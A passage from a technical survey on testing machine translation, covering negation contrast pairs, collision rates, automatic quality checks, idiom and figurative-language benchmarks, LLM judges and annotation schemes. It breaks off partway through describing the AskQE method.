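Random word swaps produce many pairs with only a vague difference in meaning. Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, instead used pairs of sentences that contradict each other. The sentences come from ACCORD, an English reasoning test whose premises are often deliberately untrue. If a translation drops the "not" from a premise, the correct answer to the question changes, and a model marked wrong may have reasoned correctly.

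The test used 710 premises, five from each of two versions of 71 questions. The two versions of a question need different numbers of reasoning steps. A program reversed the meaning of each premise by changing "does" to "does not", "is" to "is not", or the other way round, and altered nothing else. Three openly available models then translated both sentences into Spanish, Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Two were NLLB models, with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters, and the third was Google's MADLAD-400, with 3 billion. The comparison of the two translations ignored capitals and extra spaces.

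| Collisions among 710 pairs | NLLB 1.3B | NLLB 3.3B | MADLAD-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Hindi | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Swahili | 63 | 113 | 67 |
| Hausa | 7 | 6 | 31 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 3 | 309 |

All three translators had serious trouble with Swahili, where 9% to 16% of the pairs collided. The larger NLLB model did worse than the smaller one. The Spanish results were close to perfect, which agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models rarely lose a plain "not" in French, Vietnamese or Chinese. A tester shouldn't assume that a good result for negation in one language carries over to another.

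### One pair worked through by hand

One premise was "refrigerator does not cause ham_to_cook". The program removed the "not", which gave "refrigerator does cause ham_to_cook". (The underscores are in the original data.) The smaller NLLB model translated both as

*Tuseme kwamba friji haina kusababisha ham_to_cook*.

The strings are identical, so the pair counts as a collision, and at least one of the two translations must be unfaithful. If the shared translation means that the refrigerator causes the ham to cook, it is wrong for the sentence with "not"; if it means that it doesn't, it is wrong for the sentence without; and if it is too garbled to mean either, it is wrong for both. The tester doesn't need to know Swahili to reach this conclusion.

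Comparing the strings can't show which translation is wrong, because the result is the same in all three cases. Someone who knows the language can often tell. Here *haina* is a negative form, literally "it does not have", so the Swahili is closer to the sentence with "not", and the translation has reversed the meaning of the positive premise. The grammar is poor, though, and "ham_to_cook" is still in English, so a strict reader might reject both translations.

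If two contradictory sentences get the same translation, a reviewer who sees both sources has to reject at least one translation, because no ordinary sentence leaves open whether a refrigerator cooks ham. These collisions therefore need much less human judgement than those PatInv reports. The argument wouldn't apply to the two sentences about glasses, which don't contradict each other.

### Would an automatic check have caught the errors?

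Many teams run an automatic check on their translations and accept those that score above a threshold. Wang and Hu tested four such checks on the collisions:

- Back-translation entailment translates the output back into English and uses a model to estimate whether the original and the back-translation each entail the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well. The score is the lower of the two probabilities.
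- Direct entailment does the same with the English source and the foreign translation, without translating back.
- LaBSE turns sentences in different languages into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are.
- COMET-QE is a quality estimation model from 2020.

Wang and Hu set the thresholds using FLORES, a collection of sentences with human translations in many languages. For each check and language, they scored 100 human translations and chose the highest threshold that accepted at least 90 of them. They then scored each member of a collision against its own English source, since scoring both against one source would always give them the same score.

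If a check accepts both members of a pair, it must have accepted a bad translation. The table shows how often this happened for Swahili and for MADLAD-400's Yoruba output.

| | Collisions | Back-translation entailment | Direct entailment | LaBSE | COMET-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, NLLB 1.3B | 63 | 4 | 0 | 43 | 11 |
| Swahili, NLLB 3.3B | 113 | 3 | 0 | 78 | 28 |
| Swahili, MADLAD-400 | 67 | 14 | 0 | 24 | 7 |
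| Yoruba, MADLAD-400 | 309 | 309 | 309 | 1 | 144 |

With the larger NLLB model, LaBSE accepted both members of 78 of the 113 Swahili collisions, while back-translation entailment accepted both in only 3. LaBSE probably accepted so many because the two English sentences share nearly all their words, so a translation that resembles one also resembles the other. But a single back-translation can't match the meaning of two sentences that contradict each other.

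LaBSE does catch some mistranslations. Wang and Hu also gave the checks 200 Swahili translations that contradicted the English but used quite different wording, and LaBSE accepted only 3. It is weak at detecting small changes that reverse a meaning, like those in contrast pairs.

The Yoruba row reverses the ranking. MADLAD-400's Yoruba was often nonsense, and 404 of its 1,420 outputs were the same string, so most of those collisions come from the system breaking down rather than from a dropped "not". LaBSE rejected at least one member of nearly every pair, while both entailment checks accepted everything. The thresholds were set to keep 90 out of 100 good translations, and the human translations into Yoruba scored so badly on the entailment checks that their thresholds ended up close to zero (0.0006 for back-translation), which let almost any text pass. Where a check works badly in a language,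 this rule hides the problem by lowering the threshold.

Even for Swahili, the back-translation threshold for the NLLB models was only about 0.03. The thresholds would also shift with a different sample of human translations. Wang and Hu estimated the effect for the premises from the simpler version of each question, where the larger NLLB model had 72 collisions. Back-translation entailment accepted both members of 3 of these (range 1 to 13), and LaBSE accepted both members of 53 (range 23 to 69). The ranges don't overlap, so the gap between the two checks remains, but the exact counts are rough.

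Direct entailment looks perfect on Swahili, but nobody knows how many good translations of these premises it would have rejected. The counts give the minimum number of bad translations each check accepted among pairs that had already collided, so they don't measure how well a check finds ordinary translation errors.

### How far the Swahili result goes

The underscores may cause many of the collisions. They appear in 275 of the 355 pairs from the simpler version of the questions and in none of the others. When Wang and Hu replaced them with spaces and reran the larger NLLB model, collisions among those 275 pairs fell from 63 to 31.

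The second run also used a different batch size, which is the number of sentences processed at once. Batch size shouldn't affect a translation, but it can change the rounding in the calculations, and a tiny difference sometimes changes the choice of word. Among the 355 pairs that had no underscores, collisions rose from 41 to 43, and three of the 710 sentences received new translations although the English was the same. This noise is far smaller than the drop from 63 to 31, so the underscores probably mattered, but because both things changed between the runs, their effects can't be strictly separated. Testers comparing two versions of a test should change one thing at a time and record all settings, including batch size.

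The premises are also strange sentences, translated without any context. No Swahili speaker judged the translations, and Wang and Hu didn't test a translator built on a large language model. Their result is good evidence that small open translators can lose a "not" in Swahili and that common checks can miss it, but it gives no error rate for the systems that most people now use. The test is easy enough that anyone who plans to translate into Swahili can run it on their own system.

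### What a collision count misses

A collision rate is only a minimum, since translations with different wording can still lose the distinction.

*SemMT* describes a case from December 2020. An English report gave a figure for households "not containing only young people", but Google Translate's Chinese version gave it for households containing only young people. When the researchers removed "not" from the English, Google produced a different Chinese sentence. Because the two translations differed, PatInv's rule would have missed the error, even though the original translation meant the opposite of its source. The same thing happened with two sentences in which the researchers swapped "less" and "more".

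Comparing systems by their collision counts is risky because a translator that varies its wording will produce fewer identical strings than one that always chooses the same phrase, even if both lose the same distinctions. Choosing words partly at random lowers the count further. For contrast pairs on serious matters, a bilingual reader should look at a sample of the pairs that didn't collide. The reader can try to match each translation to its source without being told which is which. If that is impossible, the meaning has collapsed even though the strings differ.

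The count also leaves out every word that the tester didn't change. In a pair from the 2023 test, Bing translated a sentence about insurance policies that would pay a building's maintenance costs "during the pandemic", and a copy that ended "during the holiday". The two endings were translated differently, as they should be. But "policies" became 保单 (insurance policies) in the first translation and 政策 (policies of a government or company) in the copy, so changing the ending also changed the translation of a word that should have stayed the same.

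### Comparing translations that are similar but not identical

*Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* describes a way to catch errors like this one. A word-alignment program first links each English word to the Chinese words that translate it. The method then groups linked words from both English sentences and both translations into small sets called word closures. In the insurance example, one closure contains "policies" from each English sentence together with 保单 and 政策. The method then compares meanings within each closure. Unchanged words should have translations with similar meanings, and words the tester changed should have translations with different meanings.

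Human annotators found an error in 138 of the English-to-Chinese results from the three services, counting each pair once per service. The identical-output rule caught none of them. Word closures caught 117 but also raised 82 false alarms, about four in ten of their warnings. In every pair with an error, the swapped word was translated differently, so the errors were inconsistencies elsewhere in the sentence rather than collapse. Word closures could also detect a collapse that exact comparison misses, since they report changed words whose translations are too close in meaning.

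Zhang and colleagues use the opposite relation to PatInv's. They remove inessential words from a sentence and expect the rest of the translation to stay much the same. In "A similarly affecting scene comes a little later in the movie", Google translated "affecting" with the Chinese for "influencing". When they deleted "similarly", Google correctly used the word for "moving". This method found 73% of the errors in the original sentences for Google and 75% for Bing, compared with 2% and 1% for PatInv. About 65% of its warnings were correct. It is better suited than PatInv to finding mistranslations in real text, but it doesn't test whether a translation preserves a particular distinction.

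*SemMT* needs no second source sentence. It translates a sentence into the other language and back, and compares the two English versions, but only for quantities and logical relations such as "at least", "none" and "not containing". It converts these into regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to describe sets of strings. In one example, the original refers to "3 or more" capital letters and comes back as "no more than 3". In the notation these are [A-Z]{3,} and [A-Z]{0,3}. One of *SemMT*'s scores divides the number of strings that fit both descriptions by the number that fit at least one:

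similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Only strings of exactly three letters fit both. These account for 17,576 of the roughly 321 million strings of up to six letters, so the similarity is practically zero and the method reports an error. With these scores the researchers found 213 errors in Google Translate, compared with 173 for other measures of similarity. The method applies only to sentences that contain a quantity or logical relation of this type, which made up about 17% of the sentences in five large collections. In roughly a tenth of those, the quantity or relation was too vague to convert exactly, as with "a few". A mistake in the translation back into English can also trigger a warning.

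Testing word senses requires another approach, because an ambiguous word looks the same in both English sentences. In *Back Deduction Based Testing for Word Sense Disambiguation Ability of Machine Translation Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) use the translated word to deduce which sense of the English word the translator picked. If "shot" becomes Italian *sparo*, for example, the translator picked the gunshot sense. The researchers tested three translators, including Google's and Microsoft's, on millions of sentences, and more than 80% of the errors the test reported were real. The deduction works only if the translated word fits a single sense of the English word, and Italian *battere* fits more than one sense of "overcome".

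## Testing idioms, metaphors and other figurative phrasing

A translator can lose a figurative phrase by rendering it literally or by flattening it. Flattening keeps the basic meaning but drops the figure, so that different phrases become the same plain statement. "He kicked the bucket", "He passed away" and "He died" can all become "Er ist gestorben" in German. The German is true each time, but a reader can't tell whether the writer was joking, being gentle or stating a fact. The translator could have kept the three apart by using the flippant "Er hat den Löffel abgegeben" for the first and the gentle "Er ist entschlafen" for the second.

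Literal rendering tends to cause false collapse, and flattening tends to cause ambiguous collapse. Researchers have measured literal rendering in many languages, partly because it is easy to recognise. They have much less evidence on flattening, because most tests accept a plain paraphrase as correct.

### One idiom in two contexts

TIDE, released by Lee and colleagues in 2023, is the most direct test for collapse in idioms. For each of 512 English idioms, it has one sentence that uses the phrase literally, one that uses it figuratively, and a fragment that allows both readings, such as "had a card up his sleeve".

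To build their set of paired sentences, Lee and colleagues picked 700 dictionary idioms that could plausibly be meant literally and had GPT-4 write a figurative and a literal sentence for each. Crowdworkers then labelled each sentence without seeing its partner. GPT-4 was far more reliable at writing figurative sentences than literal ones, so the researchers dropped an idiom if even one worker doubted that its literal sentence was literal. The literal sentences in any test pairs generated by a language model should be checked just as strictly.

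Native speakers of Chinese, Korean, Hebrew and Yoruba then judged translations of 50 of the idioms. An idiom counted as correct only if the system translated the figurative sentence figuratively and the literal sentence literally. Into Chinese, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) got 76% of idioms right and Google's PaLM 2 got 72%. The dedicated translation systems adapted to context much less often. Across all the target languages, NLLB got 34.5% right and Opus MT 11.5%.

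Without context, NLLB and Opus MT translated the fragments figuratively only 4% to 20% of the time. ChatGPT did so 62% of the time in Chinese but 6% in Yoruba. Both readings of a fragment are correct, so neither is an error, but a system's default reading shows which half of a pair it is more likely to mistranslate.

Language models also lost their advantage in Yoruba, where ChatGPT's translations of the full sentences were entirely nonsensical and the dedicated translators did far better. A model that handles idioms well in Chinese may not do so in a language with little training text.

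The percentages are rough because the test used only 50 idioms and one judge per language. With 50 idioms, a score of 76% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Not every failure is a collapse. A nonsensical translation also fails, and so does an idiom in the target language that has the same two meanings as the original, even though it is a good translation.

Lee and colleagues also used an automatic measure that needs no reference translation:

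sensitivity = |c(a, l) − c(a, f)|.

Here a is the translation of the fragment on its own, l and f are the translations of the literal and figurative sentences, and c measures how fully one text is contained in another. If a system always translates the phrase the same way, a is contained about equally in l and f, and the result is close to zero. This is an easy way to find idioms that need a closer look. A high value shows only that the wording changed, not that either translation is right.

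### Idioms in real Chinese text

TIDE's sentences are short and written for the test. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) takes its idioms, both rare and common, from real Chinese news, web pages, Wikipedia articles and social media posts. In its test, IdiomEval, nine systems each translated 100 texts into English, 25 from each source. The four newer systems were not given the same texts as the five older ones. Three annotators reviewed each of the 900 translations.

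The annotators found errors in 452 of them, about half.

| Error | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 128 | The idiom has the wrong meaning |
| Partial | 105 | Only part of the idiom is translated |
| Literal | 90 | The words are translated one by one |
| No translation | 74 | The idiom's meaning is missing |
| Other | 55 | Unnatural wording, additions, repetition or several errors at once |

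GPT-4, the best system, still made errors in 28% of cases. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o translated more than 80% of the idioms in news well, but only about half of those on web pages. Yang and colleagues suspect that people use idioms in newer ways on web pages and social media. A company that wants to translate customer reviews therefore learns little from a test on news.

Literal renderings account for only a fifth of the errors, so a test that looks only for them would miss most errors. In one text about a snake on a plane, the English translation replaces the Chinese idiom for "uninvited guest" (不速之客) with "the snake". A Chinese sentence without the idiom could have received the same translation, so this is an ambiguous collapse that no reader of the English would notice.

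### Spoken idioms

Subtitling and interpreting tools have to recognise speech as well as translate it. *It's Not a Walk in the Park!* (Zaitova, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) tested this by translating German and Russian into English, with 250 idiomatic sentences and 250 news sentences per source language, all read out by a computer voice.

The COMET metric predicts how human judges would rate a translation. On this metric, Whisper, a speech model that can translate directly from audio, scored 0.84 on German news and 0.64 on German idioms. When Whisper only transcribed the German and the language model DeepSeek-V3 translated the transcript, the idiom score rose to 0.76. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.77 when it translated the original text, so transcription errors had little effect, and the main weakness was in Whisper's translation.

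Part of the drop from news to idioms may come from COMET itself or from differences between the two sets of texts. But the comparison between systems uses the same sentences, and it supports Zaitova and colleagues' advice to transcribe speech before translating it when speakers are likely to use idioms.

### How far newer models have improved

Large language models are clearly better than dedicated translation systems at figurative language. It is harder to say how much they have improved since 2023, because the later studies use different languages and tasks.

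*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 systems translate idioms, metaphors and proverbs from Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco, into English. The test set had 423 standalone expressions and 1,801 full sentences. Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated how well each translation kept the meaning, from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (perfect). The table gives the average ratings for full sentences.

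| System | No examples in the prompt | Six examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB (3.3B) | 1.62 | not tested |
| Atlas-Chat (9B), an open model for Darija | 2.76 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.18 | 3.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.68 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.82 | 4.28 |

GPT-4.1 is older than the two Claude models, so a newer release doesn't guarantee better figurative translation. The prompt mattered more than the choice between the top two models. Adding six examples of the desired kind of translation raised the scores of all three commercial models by about half a point or more, so testers should use the same prompt that the real system will use.

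R'baiti and colleagues also checked 100 of GPT-4.1's translations by hand. They marked 57 as correct and 43 as literal, and seven of the literal ones also changed the meaning in some other way. None contained hallucinations, which spoiled more than half of the outputs of the smallest model they examined. Literal translation is therefore GPT-4.1's main remaining weakness.

Some of these literal translations do less harm because the context explains them. GPT-4.1 kept the Moroccan image of covering the sun with a sieve to describe a man trying to hide what everyone can see. Most English readers would probably understand, because the next sentence says that everyone knows the truth. "It is sausage to me", the literal English for a German phrase that means "I couldn't care less", gives readers no such clue.

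The results for Persian show a similar gap between models. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) gave six models 200 English idioms and proverbs and asked for Persian ones with the same meaning. GPT-4.1 found a suitable expression for 65%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 60%, DeepSeek-R1 for 32% and Qwen3-235B for 4.5%. In 25% of its answers, GPT-4.1 gave an expression that doesn't exist in Persian, either a literal translation or an invention. In another 10%, it gave a real Persian expression with the wrong meaning. The paper counts literal translations as hallucinations because the instructions asked for an existing idiom.

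*G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun et al., 2026) is a multiple-choice test in which models match an idiom to its equivalent in another language, covering nine languages in total. Each question has four options. One wrong option is a literal translation, another shares a word with the literal translation, and the third suits the context but means the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 65%, while Ministral 8B scored 29%, barely better than guessing. Across the models, the literal translation was the most common wrong answer, especially when the target language wasn't English or Chinese.

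The answer key may lower these scores slightly. Its idioms were matched automatically by comparing their English dictionary definitions. When three language models reviewed samples from most of the language pairs, they judged only about 69% of the idiom matches to be fully equivalent. Another 24% were close but differed in qualities such as tone or intensity.

None of these studies tested the leading models at the end of 2026, and they differ too much in language and task for ChatGPT's 76% and GPT-4.1's 57 out of 100 to show a trend. They do show that models released between 2024 and early 2026 still translated many idioms word for word, especially in less widely used languages. A newer system may do much better, but its users would need to test it in their own language to find out.

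### The little evidence on flattening

A smaller experiment by Ye and colleagues comes closest to measuring flattening. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to produce an equivalent idiom in another language, with or without an English definition of the original. Two annotators sorted 189 usable answers from each version of the prompt.

| Answer | Without definition | With definition |
|---|---|---|
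| Correct idiom | 53 | 123 |
| Literal translation | 60 | 6 |
| Right meaning, but not an idiom | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong meaning | 36 | 30 |

Giving the model a definition of the idiom removed nine in ten of the literal translations but only a quarter of the plain ones. This makes sense because a definition gives the idiom's meaning but not how speakers of the other language would express it. A system that avoids every literal translation could still replace many idioms with plain wording.

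The experiment is preliminary. It used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and presented the idioms without a surrounding sentence. Its instructions also required an idiom, which a normal translation request doesn't. It didn't test whether the model translated two different idioms into the same plain phrase, which would make the flattening a collapse.

Other studies can't fill the gap because of how they mark translations. Miró Maestre and Martínez-Murillo (2026), in *Evaluating Machine Translation and Automatic Metrics in Subtitling*, took 235 colloquial Spanish expressions from films by Pedro Almodóvar and had a professional translator mark each English version as right or wrong. For "¡Qué morrazo tienes, Pepa!", the translator would accept both "You've got some nerve, Pepa!" and "You're so cheeky, Pepa!", but not "You've got a nose, Pepa!" This rule is sensible for judging meaning, but it gives no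 credit for keeping the force of a colourful phrase.

In the Moroccan collection, even the reference translations often lose the original imagery. One proverb says that someone who couldn't cope with one elephant was given another. The reference translation replaces the elephants with a "massive burden" and more weight. A program that compares translations with this reference would give a system a higher score for dropping the image.

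### Scores that favour literal translations

Many teams rely on quality estimation, but it can give high scores to wrong translations of idioms. Marmonier and colleagues tested it with 163 English sentences, each paired with a literal and an idiomatic translation. The set has 38 sentences for Spanish, 20 for French and 15 each for Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Turkish. They also joined these sentences at random into thousands of longer passages.

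They then scored everything with 11 conventional metrics and 10 language models. The metrics, from the COMET and MetricX families, are models trained to reproduce the scores that human judges gave in earlier translation competitions. They prompted the language models for a score from 0 to 100.

To see which kind of translation a system favours, they calculated a preference ratio:

PR = average score of literal translations / average score of idiomatic translations.

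A ratio above 1 means that the system scores literal translations higher than idiomatic ones, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite. MetricX predicts errors, so lower scores are better and its ratio is inverted.

Suppose a metric gives three literal translations scores of 0.82, 0.78 and 0.80, and their idiomatic counterparts 0.84, 0.80 and 0.36. The averages are 0.80 and 0.67, so the ratio of literal to idiomatic is 1.2, which indicates a bias towards literal translations. But the idiomatic version scored higher in two of the three pairs, and the ratio is above 1 only because of the 0.36. A tester with a small set of idioms should therefore also count how many pairs the metric ranks correctly.

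The size of the ratio also depends on the scale. If MetricX predicts an error score of 4 for the literal translations and 2 for the idiomatic ones, the ratio is 0.5. Converted to quality scores on MetricX's 0 to 25 scale, the same results would be 21 for the literal translations and 23 for the idiomatic ones, a ratio of 0.91. Readers can safely compare whether two systems' ratios are above or below 1, but not how far they are from 1.

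The table shows a selection of the results.

| Scoring system | Parameters | Languages with a literal bias (of 9) | Lowest and highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 2022 | 0.6 billion | 9 | 1.07 to 1.45 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 10.5 billion | 2 | 0.68 to 1.13 |
| MetricX-23 XXL | 13 billion | 8 | 0.88 to 1.72 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid Large | 1.2 billion | 7 | 0.98 to 1.51 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid XL | 3.7 billion | 0 | 0.65 to 0.98 |
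| MetricX-24-Hybrid XXL | 13 billion | 0 | 0.37 to 0.77 |
| OLMo-3 | 32 billion | 7 | 0.73 to 1.60 |
| Gemma-4 (reasoning on) | 31 billion | 0 | 0.28 to 0.49 |

Only Gemma-4-31B and the two larger versions of MetricX-24-Hybrid scored idiomatic translations above literal ones in all nine languages. Marmonier and colleagues attribute this to a combination of model size and training. The words in "ring a bell" don't reveal that it means "sound familiar", so a scoring model must have memorised the phrase and its equivalents, and larger models can memorise more. A model that hasn't memorised the idiom probably scores a literal translation higher because every word has a counterpart.

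Size alone isn't enough to pass, however. MetricX-23 XXL and MetricX-24-Hybrid XXL are equally large and were built from the same language model, but only the newer one passes. Its developers trained it on more human error annotations and on artificial examples of bad translations, and taught it to score with and without a reference. The smallest MetricX-24-Hybrid still fails in seven languages, so the new training isn't enough by itself either. OLMo-3 is about as large as Gemma-4-31B but was trained on much less non-English text. These differences in training could explain the results, but Marmonier and colleagues didn't retrain any model to test this.

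Longer passages separate the successful systems further. Marmonier and colleagues took passages of three sentences and made four versions of each, with none, one, two or all three of the idioms translated literally. A good scoring system should rank the versions in that order. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of versions. Four versions make six pairs, and without ties

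τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 6.

A perfect ranking gives 1, and a ranking with two pairs reversed gives (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. MetricX-24-Hybrid XXL averaged only 0.36 in Arabic and 0.39 in French, but reached 0.96 in Russian. Gemma-4-31B stayed above 0.7 in every language and above 0.9 in most. Even the best conventional metric may therefore fail to detect a single idiom translated literally in a page of text.

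These results are based on few idioms. For example, the longer Greek passages all reuse the same 15 sentences. The researchers also selected idioms with a well-known equivalent in the target language, which rare idioms often lack. All the source text is in English, and they tested only publicly downloadable models as judges.

A metric that gives idiomatic translations higher scores can still be poor at finding real errors. Yang and colleagues measured how closely metrics' scores correlated with human ratings of error severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Without a reference translation, MetricX-24 XXL reached only 0.09 on full sentences. The highest correlations were 0.39 on full sentences and 0.48 on the idiom alone, both from metrics that compared the output with a human translation. Most of the Chinese errors were not literal renderings, which may be why a metric can favor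 idiomatic translations but do badly on this test.

Yang and colleagues then trained language models to label each idiom translation as good or bad. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of cases it finds, averaged over good and bad translations. The best model, based on Qwen2.5, reached 0.68. GPT-4o reached 0.63 without special training but fell to 0.60 when the prompt told it to reason step by step, because it then accepted more bad translations. A detector at this level can flag translations for human review but can't replace the reviewer.

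Newer judges may be more reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash's ratings of the Moroccan translations correlated at 0.82 with the average ratings of three native speakers, although only Gemini had a reference translation. In Persian, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as the human annotators for 65% to 79% of translations, depending on which system produced them. As judges, it and GPT-4.1 both struggled most to recognise expressions that sound like idioms but don't exist.

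The wording of the question can also change a model's verdict. Hosseini and colleagues invented 200 Persian idioms, some by changing a word in a real one. For example, they replaced "moon" with "sun" in an idiom about the moon not staying behind the clouds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 45% of the fakes as real when asked whether each one was real, but 78.5% when asked whether it was fake. A tester who uses a model as a judge should ask the question both ways and send any contradictory answers to a native speaker.

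Before relying on any score, a team can run a small version of the experiment by Marmonier and colleagues. A translator writes a literal and an idiomatic translation of about 30 sentences from the team's own texts, and the team counts how often the score ranks the idiomatic one higher. If it often doesn't, the team shouldn't use the score to decide which translations need review.

### A test that marks meaning and style separately

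To test for both losses, the tester writes four sentences for each idiom instead of the usual two: one that uses the idiom figuratively, one that uses it literally, one that states the figurative meaning plainly, and one that uses another figurative phrase with a similar but distinct meaning. The table shows an invented set for translation into Spanish.

| English source | Spanish that keeps the difference | Spanish that loses it |
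|---|---|---|
| "She spilled the beans about the plan" | Se fue de la lengua y contó el plan | Derramó los frijoles sobre el plan |
| "She spilled the beans on the floor" | Derramó los frijoles en el suelo | Se fue de la lengua en el suelo |
| "She blew the whistle on the plan" | Denunció el plan | Reveló el plan |
| "She revealed the plan" | Reveló el plan | |

The first two rows test for literal rendering, and the others test for flattening. "Spilling the beans" suggests that she was indiscreet, and "blowing the whistle" suggests that the plan was wrong. If all three sentences about the plan become "Reveló el plan", the reader loses both suggestions.

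To make the test informative, the tester should choose idioms from the kind of text the system will translate, include some rare ones, and leave out any that keep their meaning when translated literally. Zaitova and colleagues, for example, excluded the Russian for "they wouldn't hurt a fly" because English has the same phrase.

Two native speakers of the target language should then read the translations one at a time, in random order and without the English source, and decide whether each phrase is figurative, literal or nonsense. The source is hidden because a reader who knows the English idiom can understand a literal translation that would baffle other readers. An idiom passes if the translations of its figurative and literal sentences both have the right meaning.

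Style should be marked separately from correctness. A bilingual reader compares each correct translation of a figurative phrase with its source and records whether the translation is figurative or plain. Zaitova and colleagues make this distinction in their annotation scheme. For the German "Es ist mir wurst", they label "I couldn't care less" as idiomatic and "It doesn't matter" as a paraphrase, and count both as correct. The reader should also note phrases with the wrong tone, such as a joke about death in a letter of condolence.

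Suppose the test has 60 idioms. The system gets both readings right for 48, so it passes on 80%. It gets the figurative sentence right for 54 but uses a plain phrase in 27 of those, so its flattening rate is 50%. A combined score would hide the difference between this system and one that always keeps the figurative phrasing but misunderstands more idioms. Neither system would suit a novel, though the first might suit a technical manual.

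Translating a figurative phrase into a plain one doesn't always collapse its meaning. To check whether it has, the bilingual reader can try to match the translations of the three sentences about the plan to their sources, as with contrast pairs whose translations differed.

New metaphors need the opposite treatment from idioms. A reader can work out "the city was a furnace" from the words themselves, so a literal translation often keeps both the meaning and the image, while a paraphrase such as "the city was very hot" keeps only the meaning. The tester should therefore count a literal translation of a new metaphor as an error only if readers of the target language fail to understand it.

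## Checking ordinary translations that have no contrast pair

A hospital that has just translated a letter to a patient wants to know whether the letter is right. It can't tell from the translation system's collision rate, and it has no second sentence and translation to compare with it. A person who reads both languages can check the letter directly. Everyone else needs an automatic check, and researchers mostly judge these checks by how closely they agree with human annotators.

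### What human annotators mark

The usual annotation scheme is multidimensional quality metrics (MQM). An annotator reads the source and the translation side by side, marks every stretch of the translation that contains an error, assigns the error a category such as mistranslation or punctuation, and rates its severity. Generally, a minor error carries a penalty of one point and a major error five. A simpler scheme, error span annotation (ESA), drops the categories and adds an overall score from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

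Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the example of the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" An annotator would mark "I" and "Spanish" as errors, and if both counted as major, the sentence would lose ten points. But the translation is good English, so someone who read only that would find nothing to correct.

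The same is true of collapse in general. If two sources have the same translation, a reader who sees only that translation has to judge it the same way in both cases, even when the translation is right for one source and wrong for the other. Literal renderings of idioms are a partial exception, because they often sound odd enough to make a reader suspicious.

Bilingual annotators can also miss ambiguous collapse, because under MQM they mark errors, and an acceptable but ambiguous translation isn't an error. A team should therefore give its annotators a list of the distinctions that matter before they start.

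Annotators also disagree about where the errors are. For 14 language pairs in 2025, WMT collected two sets of ESA annotations of the same translations. Lavie and colleagues compared the marked characters using F1, with half credit for a mark in the right place with the wrong severity. The second set scored 47% on average against the first. The best automatic system scored 13%. Agreement between annotators was 93% for Maasai, where they often marked whole passages as wrong, but only 12% for Japanese and Chinese. Two people can agree that a sentence is wrong and still mark different words, so these figures understate their agreement about whole sentences.

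### Back-translation

A back-translation check works best if a different system makes the return trip, and the reader should look at every difference from the original.

*SemMT* gives a real example of an error that back-translation can reveal. An English report stated that 5.4 million children died in 2017, more than half a million of them from diarrhoeal disease. In December 2020, Google's Chinese translation changed "more than half a million" to more than half of the 5.4 million. A faithful back-translation would return "more than half", and a reader who knows no Chinese could see that the number of deaths from diarrhoeal disease had grown from over 500,000 to over 2.7 million.

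The check misses a lost detail when the return system guesses it correctly. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "She is a nurse" becomes "O bir hemşire", which doesn't give the nurse's sex. A system that associates nursing with women will probably translate this back as "She is a nurse", which matches the original and hides the loss. If the original were "He is a nurse", the same system would still return "She is a nurse", and the mismatch would reveal the loss.

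Literal renderings of idioms are even harder to catch by back-translation. If "That name doesn't ring a bell" is translated word for word into Spanish as "Ese nombre no toca una campana", it comes back as the original sentence. A good idiomatic translation might come back as "That name doesn't sound familiar" and look like a change.

Back-translation can introduce its own errors, so it helps to repeat it with a second system. If two unrelated systems both produce "more than half", the mistake is probably in the Chinese translation.

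*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) measured how well a back-translation score would guide someone who has to accept or reject a translation. The test used medical texts translated from English into five languages, with errors marked by professional translators. The right decision was to accept a translation with minor errors at most and reject anything worse. A similarity score between the original and the back-translation led to the right decision 69% of the time.

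### Entailment in both directions

Wang and Hu tested entailment checks from source to translation and from translation to source. The direction that fails can show what went wrong.

Suppose "The patient has severe chest pain" becomes "Il paziente ha dolore al petto", which leaves out "severe". Anyone with severe chest pain has chest pain, so the source entails the translation, with a probability of perhaps 0.98. The translation doesn't entail the source, and a good model might give that direction 0.15. When only the source entails the translation, the translation has probably lost something. When only the translation entails the source, it has probably added something, and when neither entails the other, it has probably changed the meaning. Wang and Hu kept only the lower of the two probabilities, which is enough to reject a bad translation, but keeping both also shows what kind of fault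 to look for.

How well the check works depends heavily on the language, as the difference between their Swahili and Yoruba results showed. The bad translations it misses are typically sentences with two possible meanings. "Suo nipote ha l'emofilia" can be about a grandson or a nephew. A model that compares it with "Her grandson has haemophilia" may read "nipote" as "grandson" and approve the translation.

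Instructions are also awkward to check, because a sentence like "Take the tablet with food" is neither true nor false. A tester can first turn each instruction into a statement, such as "The patient should take the tablet with food".

### Asking questions about the text

A person who can't read the translation may find a wrong answer to a plain question easier to act on than a score. Ki and colleagues built AskQE for English speakers in this position. It has five steps:

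1. A language model lists simple facts that follow from the source.
2. An entailment model throws out facts that the source doesn't support.
3. Another language model writes questions, using the source and the remaining facts.
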